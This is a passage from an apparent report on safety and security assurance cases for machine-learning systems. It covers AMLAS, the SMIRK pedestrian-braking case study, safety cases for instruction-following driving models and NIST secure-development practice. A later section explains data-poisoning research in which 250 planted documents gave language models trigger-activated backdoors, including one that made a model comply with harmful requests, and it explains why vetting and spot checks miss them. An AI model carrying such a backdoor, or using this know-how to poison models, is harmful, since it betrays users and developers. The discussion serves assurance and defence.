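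The remaining source is expert judgement. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe assessors basing their confidence on test results, robustness analyses, the rigour of development and experience with comparable systems. Salako and Muhammad accept that this evidence may not determine a single correct value for that confidence, and recommend checking whether the conclusion changes when the value does. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes using an assurance case to establish confidence that a system has no faults, then using that confidence as the input to conservative Bayesian inference.

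There are good reasons to distrust such inputs. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly pre-operation assessments can go wrong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that Bloomfield and Rushby, who devised a way to calculate confidence in a case's main claim, attach little significance to the absolute values and recommend using them only for comparisons, whereas the formula here uses θ as an absolute value. Zhao and colleagues don't insist that anyone could justify the prior belief they use for a goal as strict as the one in the example. The 69 million miles should be read as showing how much a strong prior would help, not as the distance after which a regulator should approve a car.

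### What the numbers presuppose

All these calculations assume that the test resembles operation. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000 by day and one in 500 at night. If a tenth of the pedestrians in the test appear at night, the measured rate is 2.9 misses per 10,000. If the car is then used in a city where 40 per cent of pedestrians appear at night, the rate is 8.6, although the detector has not changed. Developers therefore need evidence about the conditions in which the car will operate, as well as evidence of how the detector performed in the test.

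They also assume that demands are independent. A camera taking 30 pictures a second produces 10,000 in less than six minutes, and these may show the same few people. Counting each picture as a separate demand would make the test look far more informative than it was. Bishop and colleagues treat whole trips or miles as demands and consider independence a tolerable approximation when accidents are rare. Salako and Muhammad (2025) cite work showing that small departures from independence can significantly affect the results. An assessor should therefore use these methods to calculate how much the answer would change if failures came in clusters.

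The model and its surroundings must also stay the same. Zhao and colleagues examine a vehicle that has driven 69 million fatality-free miles, just enough for the claim in the table, before its developer releases a new version or moves it to another city. The old miles help only as far as someone can justify believing that the change has not made the vehicle less safe. If the assessor is certain of this, the vehicle needs no more testing. At 99 per cent certainty it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80 per cent about 170 million, far more than the original test.

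More evidence from the old setting may not help much. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes (2026)* gives an example with a less demanding target, in which a vehicle has completed 200 scenarios without failure in its new setting. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises the worst-case confidence only from 0.844 to about 0.899, and adding more improves it little.

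Finally, the labels must be correct. Suppose a detector may miss at most one pedestrian in 10,000, and it misses 10 of the 100,000 labelled in the test pictures, so it appears to be exactly at its limit. If the labellers overlooked 50 more people in dark clothing and the detector missed them too, the true miss rate is about six times the limit, but the measured rate is unchanged.

Labelling is harder still for a system that acts. If a monitor makes the car brake and nothing happens, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain that analysts must then work out what would have happened without the braking, and the paper's calculations don't model the uncertainty in the resulting labels. They also found that records without enough detail can make a system look better than it is. In one example, a monitor fails once. An assessor who knows whether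 the failure was a missed danger or a false alarm can never regain the required confidence, because the stated beliefs allow that an acceptable monitor would almost never fail in that way. An assessor whose records show only that a failure occurred can regain it after a finite number of successes. The remedy is to argue for a separate minimum rate for each kind of error.

A developer who relies on measured performance therefore still needs evidence beyond the test score. This includes process evidence, such as version records and audits that indicate roughly how many people the labellers missed. The developer also needs data about the street to show that the test resembles it, and an analysis of how failures cluster to support the claim about independence.

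## How does an assurance case connect the machine-learning process to a safety claim?

A developer can have good test scores, version records, audits of the labels and data about the street, and still have no account of how these support a safety claim. Researchers at the University of York devised Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method for writing such an account. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) set out the first version. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) updated it and added a worked example about stop signs. Developers follow AMLAS while they build the component. At the end of each stage, they fill in a template, called an argument pattern, with their own evidence. The completed patterns together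 form the component's safety case.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS starts from safety requirements for the whole system, which engineers derive from a conventional hazard analysis.

| Stage | What the developers produce | Claim it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Scoping | Descriptions of the system, its environment and the component; the safety requirements that fall to the component | The component meets its share of the system's safety requirements in the stated environment |
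| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for the model's performance and robustness; results of checking them | A model that meets these requirements does what the system needs from the component |
| 3. Data | Requirements for the data; separate development, internal test and verification sets; a log of how the team made them | The data are good enough for developing and checking the model |
| 4. Learning | The model; a log of design decisions and the reasons for them; internal test results | The team chose a suitable model and developed it appropriately |
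| 5. Verification | Results on data that played no part in development, and sometimes mathematical proofs | The model meets its requirements on new inputs |
| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions; integration tests; arrangements for monitoring | The component meets its safety requirements inside the real system and continues to do so |

The stage 1 claim is at the top of the component's case, and the other claims support it. The learned component's requirements may be less demanding if another part of the system provides a backup. An AMLAS argument includes the explicit assumption that the hazard analysis produced the right system requirements. A developer therefore needs a separate argument for the rest of the system, and Hawkins and colleagues warn against using AMLAS without other safety standards.

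Stage 2 can involve a lot of reasoning, as the stop-sign example shows. Engineers first decide how many signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparing it with a careful human driver. They divide that number by the number of signs along those miles to get the acceptable chance of missing one. The camera takes many pictures of each sign as the car approaches, so the engineers can work out how many of those pictures the detector has to get right. Paterson and colleagues arrive at 95 per cent of pictures taken within 80 metres of the sign. They also allow false detections in fewer than 1 per cent of pictures and position errors of up to 1.2 metres.

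They then replace these three requirements with a minimum of 0.90 on mean average precision, a standard score for object detectors. The developer has to show that a detector scoring 0.90 satisfies all three, because very few false detections can offset too many misses in a single score. A reader who saw only the final score would not know that the replacement needed justification.

In stage 3, developers check that the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For example, if a team building a detector for British roads has pictures from Germany, it must remove signs that British drivers never see. The verification set need not be balanced, because it should contain plenty of difficult cases, such as fog. In stage 6, engineers may have to compress the model to fit the car's computer. This can make the model less accurate, so they repeat the verification tests on that computer.

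The stages also feed back into one another. If a detector fails in fog, the developers may have to collect more data, train a different model or reconsider the requirement.

### Assurance claim points

Much of the evidence from stages 3 and 4 is process evidence, such as logs, reviews and reasons for decisions. A well-kept training log does not show that a detector finds pedestrians, so it needs a different place in the argument from a test result. In GSN, it can go in a separate argument about why a reader should trust a link in the diagram, such as the link between a claim and its evidence or between a claim and the lower claims that support it. A mark on the link, called an assurance claim point, leads to this separate argument. Holloway similarly separated the argument that aircraft software is correct from the argument that the evidence is good enough to believe.

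Suppose a detector misses 10 of 100,000 labelled pedestrians, and the developer claims that it misses at most a few in 10,000. An assurance claim point on the link between the result and the claim could lead to an audit in which other people relabel 2,000 of the pictures. The audit gives a reason to trust the count of 100,000, though it gives no information about the detector.

In AMLAS, the claim that the model meets its safety requirements refers to a particular model and particular data. Paterson and colleagues put an assurance claim point on each reference. The point on the data leads to the stage 3 argument about the data, and the point on the model leads to the stage 4 argument about how the team developed the model. A reviewer can then ask which link a given record supports, and how much of the case would fail if the record were false. If a record supports no link, either the work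 it documents was unnecessary or the argument is incomplete.

Every link could have an argument of this kind, but including them all would soon make the diagrams unreadable, so Paterson and colleagues leave some out. A developer must therefore judge which links are doubtful enough to need one.

### SMIRK: from hazards to requirements

SMIRK is a research demonstrator of an emergency braking system for pedestrians, and it runs only in a driving simulator, ESI Pro-SiVIC. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for its learned component, along with the code and data, and warned against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. They believe this was the first full application of AMLAS by people other than its inventors. SMIRK's pedestrian detector has about 7.5 million parameters and is much older and simpler than today's driving models, so it shows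 little about what those models can do. But the published evidence lets readers follow the safety argument from end to end.

The operational design domain is deliberately easy. The car drives at up to 70 kilometres per hour on a single-lane country road, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

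At a workshop, the developers identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking. This can be fatal too, and the driver has almost no chance of counteracting it.

The system requirement covers both hazards: SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The developers divided it into two requirements for the learned component:

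- It must identify a pedestrian whenever the radar predicts a collision in less than 4 seconds.
- It must reject false alarms caused by input that does not resemble the training data.

The radar detects an object and estimates the time to a collision. If that is less than 4 seconds, the detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera picture. If it finds one, a "safety cage" checks the result before the car brakes. The main part of the cage is a second neural network, which compresses the part of the picture showing the object and then reconstructs it. The network learned to do this from the training images, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the object is unlike anything in them. In that case, the cage rejects the detection, and the car leaves any braking to the driver.

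The developers also wrote 20 requirements for the data. For example, the pictures must show pedestrians at distances from 10 to 100 metres and at speeds from 0 to 15 kilometres per hour. The box marking a pedestrian must contain the whole person and be at most 10 per cent larger than necessary in any dimension. Other requirements cover the balance of ages and genders.

To meet these requirements, the developers scripted 616 scenarios for each of the simulator's eight human figures and 100 scenarios with basic shapes such as cones. They trained the detector on a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes and a woman in business casual clothes. The verification set contained a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker, none of whom had appeared in the training or internal test data. Engineers from a firm that had not helped develop the model led the verification.

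### SMIRK's test results

The verification set had 208,884 images. The table gives the results for the detector alone and for the detector with the safety cage.

| Requirement | Limit used in the test | Detector alone | With safety cage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct detections as a share of images, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians as a share of images, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
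| False detections per 100 images, within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

*Verification results reported by Borg and colleagues.*

The first row makes the detector look worse than it is, because some of the images contain no pedestrian to detect. In the third row, a detection counts as false if the predicted box overlaps too little with the true one, so some "false" detections are real pedestrians with badly drawn boxes, and braking for them would be correct.

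The detector also had to place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position, and its largest error was 12.8 centimetres. The component had to process at least 10 images a second, and in the system tests it took at most about 52 milliseconds per image.

The developers then tested the whole braking system. Combining all their settings for the pedestrian's appearance, speed, position and direction and the car's speed would have produced 2,430 scenarios, so they chose 25 that together covered every pair of settings. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In another 13 scenarios, which used basic shapes instead of pedestrians, it never braked. It also passed all 38 tests when the developers randomly changed the numerical settings by up to 10 per cent.

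Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets its requirements. Two links in the argument show how much depends on the warrants.

### A test set from the same simulator

The first link connects the verification results to a claim about performance.

- Claim: the component meets its performance requirements throughout its operational design domain.
- Evidence: the results on the 208,884 verification images.
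- Warrant: the images represent the operational design domain, and the developers did not use them to build the model. The results therefore indicate how the component will perform on pedestrians it has not encountered before.
- Defeater: the same simulator produced the training and verification images. The detector may depend on features of the simulator's graphics that real pedestrians do not share.

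The defeater shows that keeping the two sets apart protects against only one kind of error, in which the model does well because it has effectively been given the answers. Separation does not help if both sets differ from the real world in the same way. This does not show that any of the results are wrong.

One response is to narrow the claim to roads and pedestrians in the simulator ESI Pro-SiVIC. Borg and colleagues in effect do this by restricting SMIRK to the simulator, and the evidence for the narrower claim is reasonably good. The simulator has only eight human figures, and the verification set includes 616 scenarios for each of three of them.

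A carmaker could not accept that restriction, so it would need more evidence. It could photograph people on a test track, recreate the same scenes in the simulator and compare the detector's errors on the two sets of images. It would also need to check the radar. SMIRK's developers gave all pedestrians the same radar signature and all basic shapes a single simple one, and they acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the system test results. Even moving SMIRK to another simulator would require new tests, because they had previously found that very similar scenarios could produce considerably different results in different simulators.

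### A pedestrian who looks unfamiliar

The second link concerns the safety cage. Its warrant is mostly implicit in the published case.

- Claim: the safety cage prevents ghost braking, and the component still identifies pedestrians reliably.
- Evidence: with the cage, false detections within 80 metres fell from 330 to 23, and the cage rejected every basic shape. The component stayed within its limit for missed pedestrians.
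- Warrant: an object that looks unlike the training images is not a pedestrian.
- Defeater: a real pedestrian may look unlike anyone in the training images.

The published results support the defeater. Within 80 metres, the cage increased missed detections from 210 to 2,972. Over the whole verification set it caused 2,762 extra misses, all at less than 50 metres, and 2,546 of these were in images of the construction worker, probably because his clothes looked less like those in the training images than the businesswoman's did.

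The construction worker should appear in about a third of the close images, which implies that SMIRK missed him in 8 to 9 per cent of the close images that show him. This is above the 7 per cent limit, but the limit applies to all pedestrians together, and the overall miss rate is 3.2 per cent. Borg and colleagues separately checked children, whom they considered the most troublesome group, and the component easily met its limits for them.

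A miss in a single image need not cause an accident, since the camera takes 10 images a second. SMIRK braked in all four system tests with the construction worker. However, once the cage has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it in later images, so one early rejection could prevent SMIRK from braking at all.

The developers could add construction workers to the training data. That might solve the problem, but the construction worker would no longer be an unfamiliar pedestrian, so they would need a new figure for the verification set. They could instead make the cage less strict and accept more ghost braking, or let it reconsider an object it had rejected. They could also change the claim by setting a separate limit for each kind of pedestrian, but SMIRK would then probably fail until they had fixed the cage.

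The claim about ghost braking also needs narrowing, because the developers tested it only with basic shapes. Objects appear beside the simulated road only if someone scripts them, so the detector was never tested on the animals and rubbish bins found beside real roads. Borg and colleagues list this lack of variety among their main lessons. During development, they also found that the cage could not reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians at close range, so they applied this check only to objects at least 10 metres away. SMIRK therefore runs without the check when an object is closest.

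### The same evidence as a checklist

Suppose an auditor received SMIRK's evidence as a compliance checklist. AMLAS, in the version the developers used, has 34 documents and other items, and SMIRK has all of them. Some of the entries might read:

- Engineers formally inspected the requirements and the data specification: yes.
- The team kept the verification data separate from the training data: yes.
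- An independent team verified the model: yes.
- The component met its performance limits: yes.
- The system passed its tests: yes.

An auditor with only these entries would not learn that both sets of images came from one simulator, or that the construction worker accounted for most of the extra misses. Nor would the auditor learn from the last entry that two of the tests ended in collisions. SMIRK passed a pedestrian test if it started braking, which it did in all 25. In one collision, a pedestrian started 20 metres from the car and ran towards it, and the car hit her at 58 kilometres per hour, having barely slowed. In the other, the car slowed from 40 to 11 kilometres per hour before the impact. Starting to brake is good evidence of safety only if the car starts early enough to prevent or reduce harm, and the first collision is a clear defeater for that warrant.

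The checklist would also leave out the reason for the 93 per cent limit. Borg and colleagues took the limit from an example in the AMLAS guidance and tested whether it suited SMIRK, whereas the engineers in the stop-sign example derive theirs from an acceptable rate of harm. Writing the case as an argument makes the weak warrant for the 93 per cent limit easier to notice, because readers can look for it.

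A checklist would reveal other weaknesses just as well. The detector alone has a false-detection figure of 0.21 against a limit of 0.1, and any auditor who compared the two would see that it needs the cage. An auditor could just as easily find a missing document or a verification team that reported to the developers.

One discrepancy would probably be easier to find with a checklist. The written requirement is that 99 per cent of sequences of five images have no more than one miss, which allows 1 per cent to fail. The test allowed 3 per cent to fail. With the safety cage, 2.3 per cent failed, so the component passed the test but did not meet the written requirement. An auditor tracing each test back to its requirement should catch this, yet the published safety case reports that all the requirements are met.

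SMIRK's case also shows that developers can use an argument pattern as a checklist. For most stages, the written argument is little more than a statement that the listed documents fill in the AMLAS pattern. Reviewers can use the pattern to find where a warrant should be, but someone still has to challenge that warrant. One example is not enough evidence to tell whether reviewers do this better with a case than with a checklist.

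### Driving systems that take instructions

SMIRK responds only to the road, but some newer driving systems also take instructions from their passengers. These systems use vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and ordinary-language instructions into driving actions, often with an explanation in words. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues propose RAISE, a method for writing safety cases for such systems, and apply it to SimLingo, a research system that drives in the CARLA simulator.

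These systems have a hazard that SMIRK lacks. A passenger might tell the car to reverse when a child is behind it, and the car might reverse even if every sensor is working and the model has interpreted the instruction correctly.

Yu and colleagues made two main changes to deal with this. First, they added "safe events" to the hazard analysis, which normally covers only what happens when something goes wrong. A safe event describes the expected outcome when the system accepts a safe instruction. They considered nine driving situations, including overtaking, reversing and waiting at an intersection.

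The second change was to the argument, which now has one pattern for rejecting dangerous instructions and another for accepting safe ones. A car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first pattern but could be dangerous if a passenger needed it to stop. Feakins and colleagues found that one language model refused an instruction to stop.

The patterns tie each claim to a driving situation because the same instruction can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. An instruction to reverse is reasonable in an empty driveway, so a developer could not rely on a list of forbidden instructions. The evidence has to show that the system correctly distinguishes safe instructions from dangerous ones in the situation where it receives them.

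RAISE also organises the case differently from AMLAS. AMLAS follows the stages of training, and Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with traditional learned components rather than large language models. RAISE users start with the documents and outputs of an existing driving system, divide the top claim by function and situation, and look for evidence to support each part. This suits a carmaker that did not train the model, but the two new patterns are about behaviour, so they do not replace what it would learn from the training records.

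The work on SimLingo is an early demonstration of how to structure the argument, but it is not evidence that SimLingo is safe. The nine situations are common ones that the researchers selected. The researchers leave ambiguous and deliberately malicious instructions for future patterns to cover, although passengers will certainly give ambiguous ones. They also plan to try the method on other driving systems.

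### Keeping the case current

A safety case applies to a specific model, trained on specific data and used in a specific setting. When one of these changes, the developer must work out which claims are no longer supported. Paterson and colleagues apply the deployment stage to the first release and every update, but many changes also affect earlier stages. The table is based on how the AMLAS stages depend on one another.

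| Change | What the developer must argue again | What may carry over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining on the same data | The learning argument, including any thresholds chosen for the old model; all test results | Hazards, requirements and the data argument |
| New or relabelled data | All of the above, plus the data argument and the independence of the verification set | Hazards and requirements, if the setting is the same |
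| A new computer or a compressed model | The deployment argument, with verification tests repeated on the new hardware | Data and learning arguments |
| A new setting, such as driving at night | Every stage, starting with the description of the environment and the hazards | Some data and test results for conditions that have not changed |
| A surprising event in service | The claim that the event contradicts, and every claim that depends on it | Depends on the cause |

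If SMIRK's developers retrained the detector with pictures of construction workers, the hazards and the limits on misses and false detections would stay the same. However, the developers would have to choose a new confidence threshold above which the detector reports a pedestrian, because they chose the current one, 0.448, from the old model's results. The safety cage has its own network and threshold, so retraining the detector alone would not stop the cage from rejecting construction workers. The developers would also have to repeat the tests for children and businesswomen, because retraining can change how the detector responds to people who were not in the new pictures.

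Developers need to monitor the system in service to detect changes. Paterson and colleagues distinguish online from offline monitoring. Online monitoring compares the running component's performance with its safety requirements, so that the system can switch to a backup or a safer mode. Offline monitoring looks for changes in the surroundings or the organisation that could make the requirements themselves unsuitable. They say it is still an open question how to build monitors that keep the requirements and the verification evidence valid throughout a system's life.

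An AI system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer shows why offline monitoring matters. Its developers had applied AMLAS, but deployment revealed problems that nobody had identified during design. In one, the system classified a sample correctly but marked too little of the tissue on its map. A test that counted only correct classifications would have counted this as a success. The developers had to reopen the hazard analysis because the requirements derived from it did not cover this failure.

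SMIRK could have a similar problem. Its requirements cover only upright pedestrians, so it could meet all of them and still fail to brake for someone lying in the road. To fix this, the developers would have to change the requirement, collect pictures of people lying down rather than more pictures of people walking, and then retrain and retest the detector. They could instead exclude people lying down from the operational design domain, but they would then need a reason to believe that the car will not encounter any.

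## Does the same reasoning hold for security?

A person lying in the road might unintentionally expose a gap in a detector's requirements, but an attacker would look for one on purpose. Security engineers therefore need to consider who might cause a failure, as well as how often one would happen by accident. A security claim depends on a disciplined process as much as a safety claim does, but inferring it from the process records is harder to justify.

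### The secure development lifecycle

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a set of practices that developers can add to whatever lifecycle they already use. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft revision, sorts the practices into four groups: preparing the organisation, protecting the software from tampering, producing software with few vulnerabilities, and responding to the vulnerabilities that remain after release. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use, such as a coding mistake, an insecure setting or a wrong assumption about whom to trust.

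Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, supplement the framework for developers of large AI models. Their recommendations include:

- Threat modelling: developers work out how someone might attack the system. For an AI model, they should consider poisoned training data, theft of the weights and malicious prompts.
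- Code review: people or tools look for weaknesses in the code, including the code for AI models. Developers should also scan the models themselves for hidden malicious behaviour.
- Dependency control: developers check the origin and integrity of anything they obtain from others, including models and data sets.
- Data checks: before training, developers look for signs of tampering and record which data have no known origin.
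- Vulnerability handling: developers collect reports of problems, fix them and look for the root causes. They also decide in advance when they would stop using a model or return to an earlier version.

NIST does not intend either document as a checklist. Developers choose the practices that suit their risks, and they must define terms such as "well-secured" for themselves. A customer therefore learns little from a supplier's statement that it follows the SSDF without knowing which practices the supplier chose and how it defined the terms.

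The records can support some useful security claims, but each is easy to confuse with a stronger one.

| Record | Claim it can support | Stronger claim that needs other evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital signature on the weights | The customer has the model that the developer released | The released model has no hidden malicious behaviour |
| Threat model | The developers considered the listed attacks | The list is complete, and the defences work |
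| List of outside components and their versions | No component had a publicly known vulnerability on a given date | No component has an undiscovered vulnerability |
| Log of vulnerability reports and fixes | The developer usually fixes reported problems within a stated time | Attackers do not know of an unreported problem |

The signature does the same job as the version records in the braking example. Booth and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement that developers can track source code much better than they can track the collection and processing of data that lead to the final weights. They ask developers to document whatever the secure practices do not cover, which would give anyone writing an assurance case a list of gaps to address.

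### An attacker chooses the input

Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, writes that defenders are uncertain about the whole system, while an attacker needs to resolve uncertainty about only one path through it.

Failure-free testing is much less informative about security than about reliability. The 3/p rule assumes that future inputs will resemble the test inputs, but an attacker can choose one that the testers never tried. Suppose a language model misbehaves only when it receives a particular six-word phrase. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10²⁴ possible phrases, so a million random tests have about one chance in 10¹⁸ of including the right one. An attacker who knew the phrase could make the model fail every time, even though it would be extremely reliable for ordinary users.

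Developers can learn more by asking skilled people to attack the system. If these testers fail, that is evidence that attackers with similar abilities would fail too. A failed two-week attempt without the source code does not show that someone with a stolen copy and six months would also fail. A security case must therefore state the attacker's assumed knowledge, access and resources. For a pedestrian detector, the claim might cover attackers who can place objects in front of the camera but have no access to the weights or training data.

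*Principles Based Assurance (PBA)*, from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has an example of such an assumption. The NCSC, Britain's technical authority on cyber security, offers Cyber Resilience Testing for products connected to the internet or another less trusted network. The test assumes a "commodity threat" (roughly, attackers who use widely available tools), so a good result is not evidence that the product would withstand a foreign intelligence service.

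The assumption can also become outdated. UKAuthority's *NCSC points to principles based assurance for technology* quotes an NCSC official, Helen L, warning that a capability needing strong motivation and resources today "can quickly turn into an off-the-shelf attack tomorrow". The claim about the product would then no longer cover the attackers it faces, even if the product had not changed.

### Poisoned training data

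Developers of large language models collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In a poisoning attack, an attacker tries to change a model's behaviour by getting malicious examples into its training data. The attacker often wants to create a backdoor, unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests because testers do not know the trigger.

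Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. A team including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

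They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. The larger models received more clean text, in proportion to their size. The researchers also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for 72 models in all.

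The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. It did not work in tests with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. An earlier study had assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1 per cent, which for this model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

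Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the further training developers give a model after it has learned from general text. The backdoor in that experiment made a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse, and its success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

The study does not show that 250 documents would compromise a current commercial model. The largest models tested had 13 billion parameters, and the researchers chose the gibberish backdoor partly because it is easy to measure. Other backdoors may need more documents. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The researchers also assumed that the attacker could get the documents into the training data, which may be the hard part.

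Even with these limits, the result undermines the inference that a model is free of backdoors because nearly all of its training data was vetted. Suppose the developer of the largest model makes this claim after staff vetted 99.99 per cent of the training documents. If clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, there are about 155 million documents in total, of which about 15,500 were not vetted. That is more than 60 times the number that was enough to create a backdoor in the experiment.

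A spot check would not solve this problem. If 250 of the 155 million documents are poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 1.6 per cent chance of including at least one. Reviewers would need to read about 1.9 million documents for a 95 per cent chance of encountering one, and they would also have to recognise it as poisoned.

Vetting is still worth doing. If a filter removes 99 per cent of poisoned documents, an attacker has to place 25,000 to get 250 through. Records of the vetting therefore support a claim that poisoning the model would be difficult. To support the claim that the model has no backdoor, the developer also needs a warrant that too few poisoned documents got through to create one. No percentage of vetted data can provide this by itself, and the number of documents needed probably depends on the backdoor. Scanning the finished model would help only if there were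 good evidence that the scan could find the relevant kind of backdoor.

Developers can also make a claim that does not depend on the weights being free of backdoors. Suppose a bank uses a language model to draft replies to customers, and separate conventional software controls all payments. A backdoor could still cause a false or offensive reply, but engineers could examine the payment software to support the claim that no message can cause an unauthorised payment. The supplement by Booth and colleagues similarly advises developers to consider checking that a model does not make significant security decisions without a person involved. Giving the model less control strengthens the developer's argument, but it may defeat the purpose of some products.

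### From process records to security claims

The car industry already has a standard that requires both a process and an argument. ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles. It requires a cybersecurity case, which is an argument for the security of a vehicle system or component, supported by documents from the rest of the process.

The process includes a threat analysis, in which engineers identify possible attacks and rate how feasible each one is. One method in the standard bases the rating on the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment that an attacker would need. These ratings make the assumptions about attackers explicit, and engineers can then explain in the cybersecurity case why the defences are good enough. For a learned component, they would also have to explain why the data checks are good enough.

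The NCSC has moved further from compliance checks. According to the Quantum Communications Hub, a British research programme, the NCSC announced in a white paper that it would replace its "one size fits all" checklists with an approach based on principles. One reason, given in the NCSC's *Is your product digitally resilient?*, is that new technology may fail traditional compliance checks because standards are slow to keep up with it.

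*Making Principles Based Assurance a reality*, a post by the NCSC's technical director for assurance, Duncan A, describes the procedure. The NCSC turns each security principle into a set of claims that would be true of an ideal product. The manufacturer adapts these to its own product, or proposes different ones if the product is new, and an assessor gathers evidence for and against each claim. If the evidence contradicts a claim or only partly supports it, the assessor reports a risk which the product has not been shown to manage.

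Suppose the manufacturer of an office router claims that it installs only genuine updates. Tests confirm this for updates over the internet, but nobody has tested updates from a memory stick. The report would then include the risk that someone who can reach the router might install altered software. A firm that keeps its router in a locked room might accept that risk, while a café with the router on the counter might not. A pass certificate would give both buyers the same result, even though their risks differ.

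In 2022, Duncan A still expected the NCSC to issue certificates confirming that independent assessors had followed the proper process. BSI, the British standards body, says that Cyber Resilience Testing has no certificates and no minimum level that a product must meet. The NCSC chose this so that buyers would not rely on a certificate that did not suit their own risks. But buyers must then be able to interpret a statement of risk, and many small firms have nobody who can. RISCS's *Assurance by Principle* (2023), a policy report on the new approach, recommended that the NCSC maintain a team specialising in communicating assurance.

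### Objections to an explicit security case

A detailed security case can go out of date within a day. If a researcher publishes a new kind of attack, a claim that seemed well supported may now be false, and engineers might have to choose between revising a long document and fixing the product.

A compliance file has the same problem, but it is harder to see because the file doesn't list the assumptions behind its conclusions. Dykstra proposes recording these assumptions and tracking when they stop being true. He also suggests measuring "invalidation latency", in effect the delay before people learn that a conclusion is no longer supported. Duncan A expects manufacturers to collect evidence as part of their engineering work so that they can update their statements continuously. These replies are convincing only if somebody maintains the case, and a neglected case could be worse than none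 if customers continue to trust it.

The other objection is that a published case could help attackers. An honest case describes the defences, the untested conditions and the remaining weaknesses, which is much of what an attacker would want to know.

Cryptographers traditionally answer this objection with Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. This is a good reason not to rely on secrecy, but it does not fully answer the objection. The owner of a compromised key can replace it quickly, whereas a developer may need months to remove a weakness from a learned component.

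A better reply is that the objection is a good argument against publishing the full case but a weak one against writing it, because developers can keep part of it private. Independent assessors can examine all the evidence, while customers receive a statement of the risks that omits the details of unfixed weaknesses. Fewer people can then find mistakes in the case, and the developer must protect the document as carefully as the weights.

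### A security fix that needs a safety check

One of Dykstra's examples is an AI-mediated update to an automated insulin delivery system, in which he says security, safety and clinical function are inseparable. The following version has invented details. A learned component in an insulin pump sets the dose, and a researcher reports that someone nearby could change the dose by radio. The manufacturer has made two promises:

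- Security: patients receive a fix for any serious vulnerability within 7 days.
- Safety: no new version reaches patients until it has passed 30 days of verification.

Two auditors could each approve one of these promises. One would find a sensible procedure for urgent fixes in the security file, and the other would find a sensible procedure for checking changes in the safety file. Neither would need to ask whether the manufacturer could follow both procedures for the same update.

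In a combined case, both promises would support the claim that the pump does not deliver a dangerous dose, whether through accident or attack. A reviewer could then see that the manufacturer cannot keep both and needs a reason for choosing one over the other. The manufacturer could release the fix early, with less verification, if the attack seemed more dangerous than a faulty update. It could also tell patients to switch off the radio and set their doses by hand for 30 days, but people make mistakes with manual doses. Returning to the previous version might not help, because that version could have passed every safety test and still have the vulnerability.

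The manufacturer could reduce the conflict by keeping the radio software separate from the dosing model. If engineers can show that a change to one cannot affect the other, most of the evidence about dosing remains valid and the checks may take only a few days. Separation would not help if the vulnerability were in the model itself. In the supplement, Booth and colleagues recommend that developers retest a model whenever they retrain it, and that they consider the time and cost of rebuilding when planning how to respond to a vulnerability.

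Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that developers of autonomous vehicles include security in the hazard analysis, and review it when a safety-related component changes or new information about threats appears. They also point out that diverse components can make a vehicle safer but may give attackers more to attack. A second pedestrian detector, for example, would have its own training data, which an attacker could poison.

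## Do regulators and standards ask for a process, an explicit case or both?

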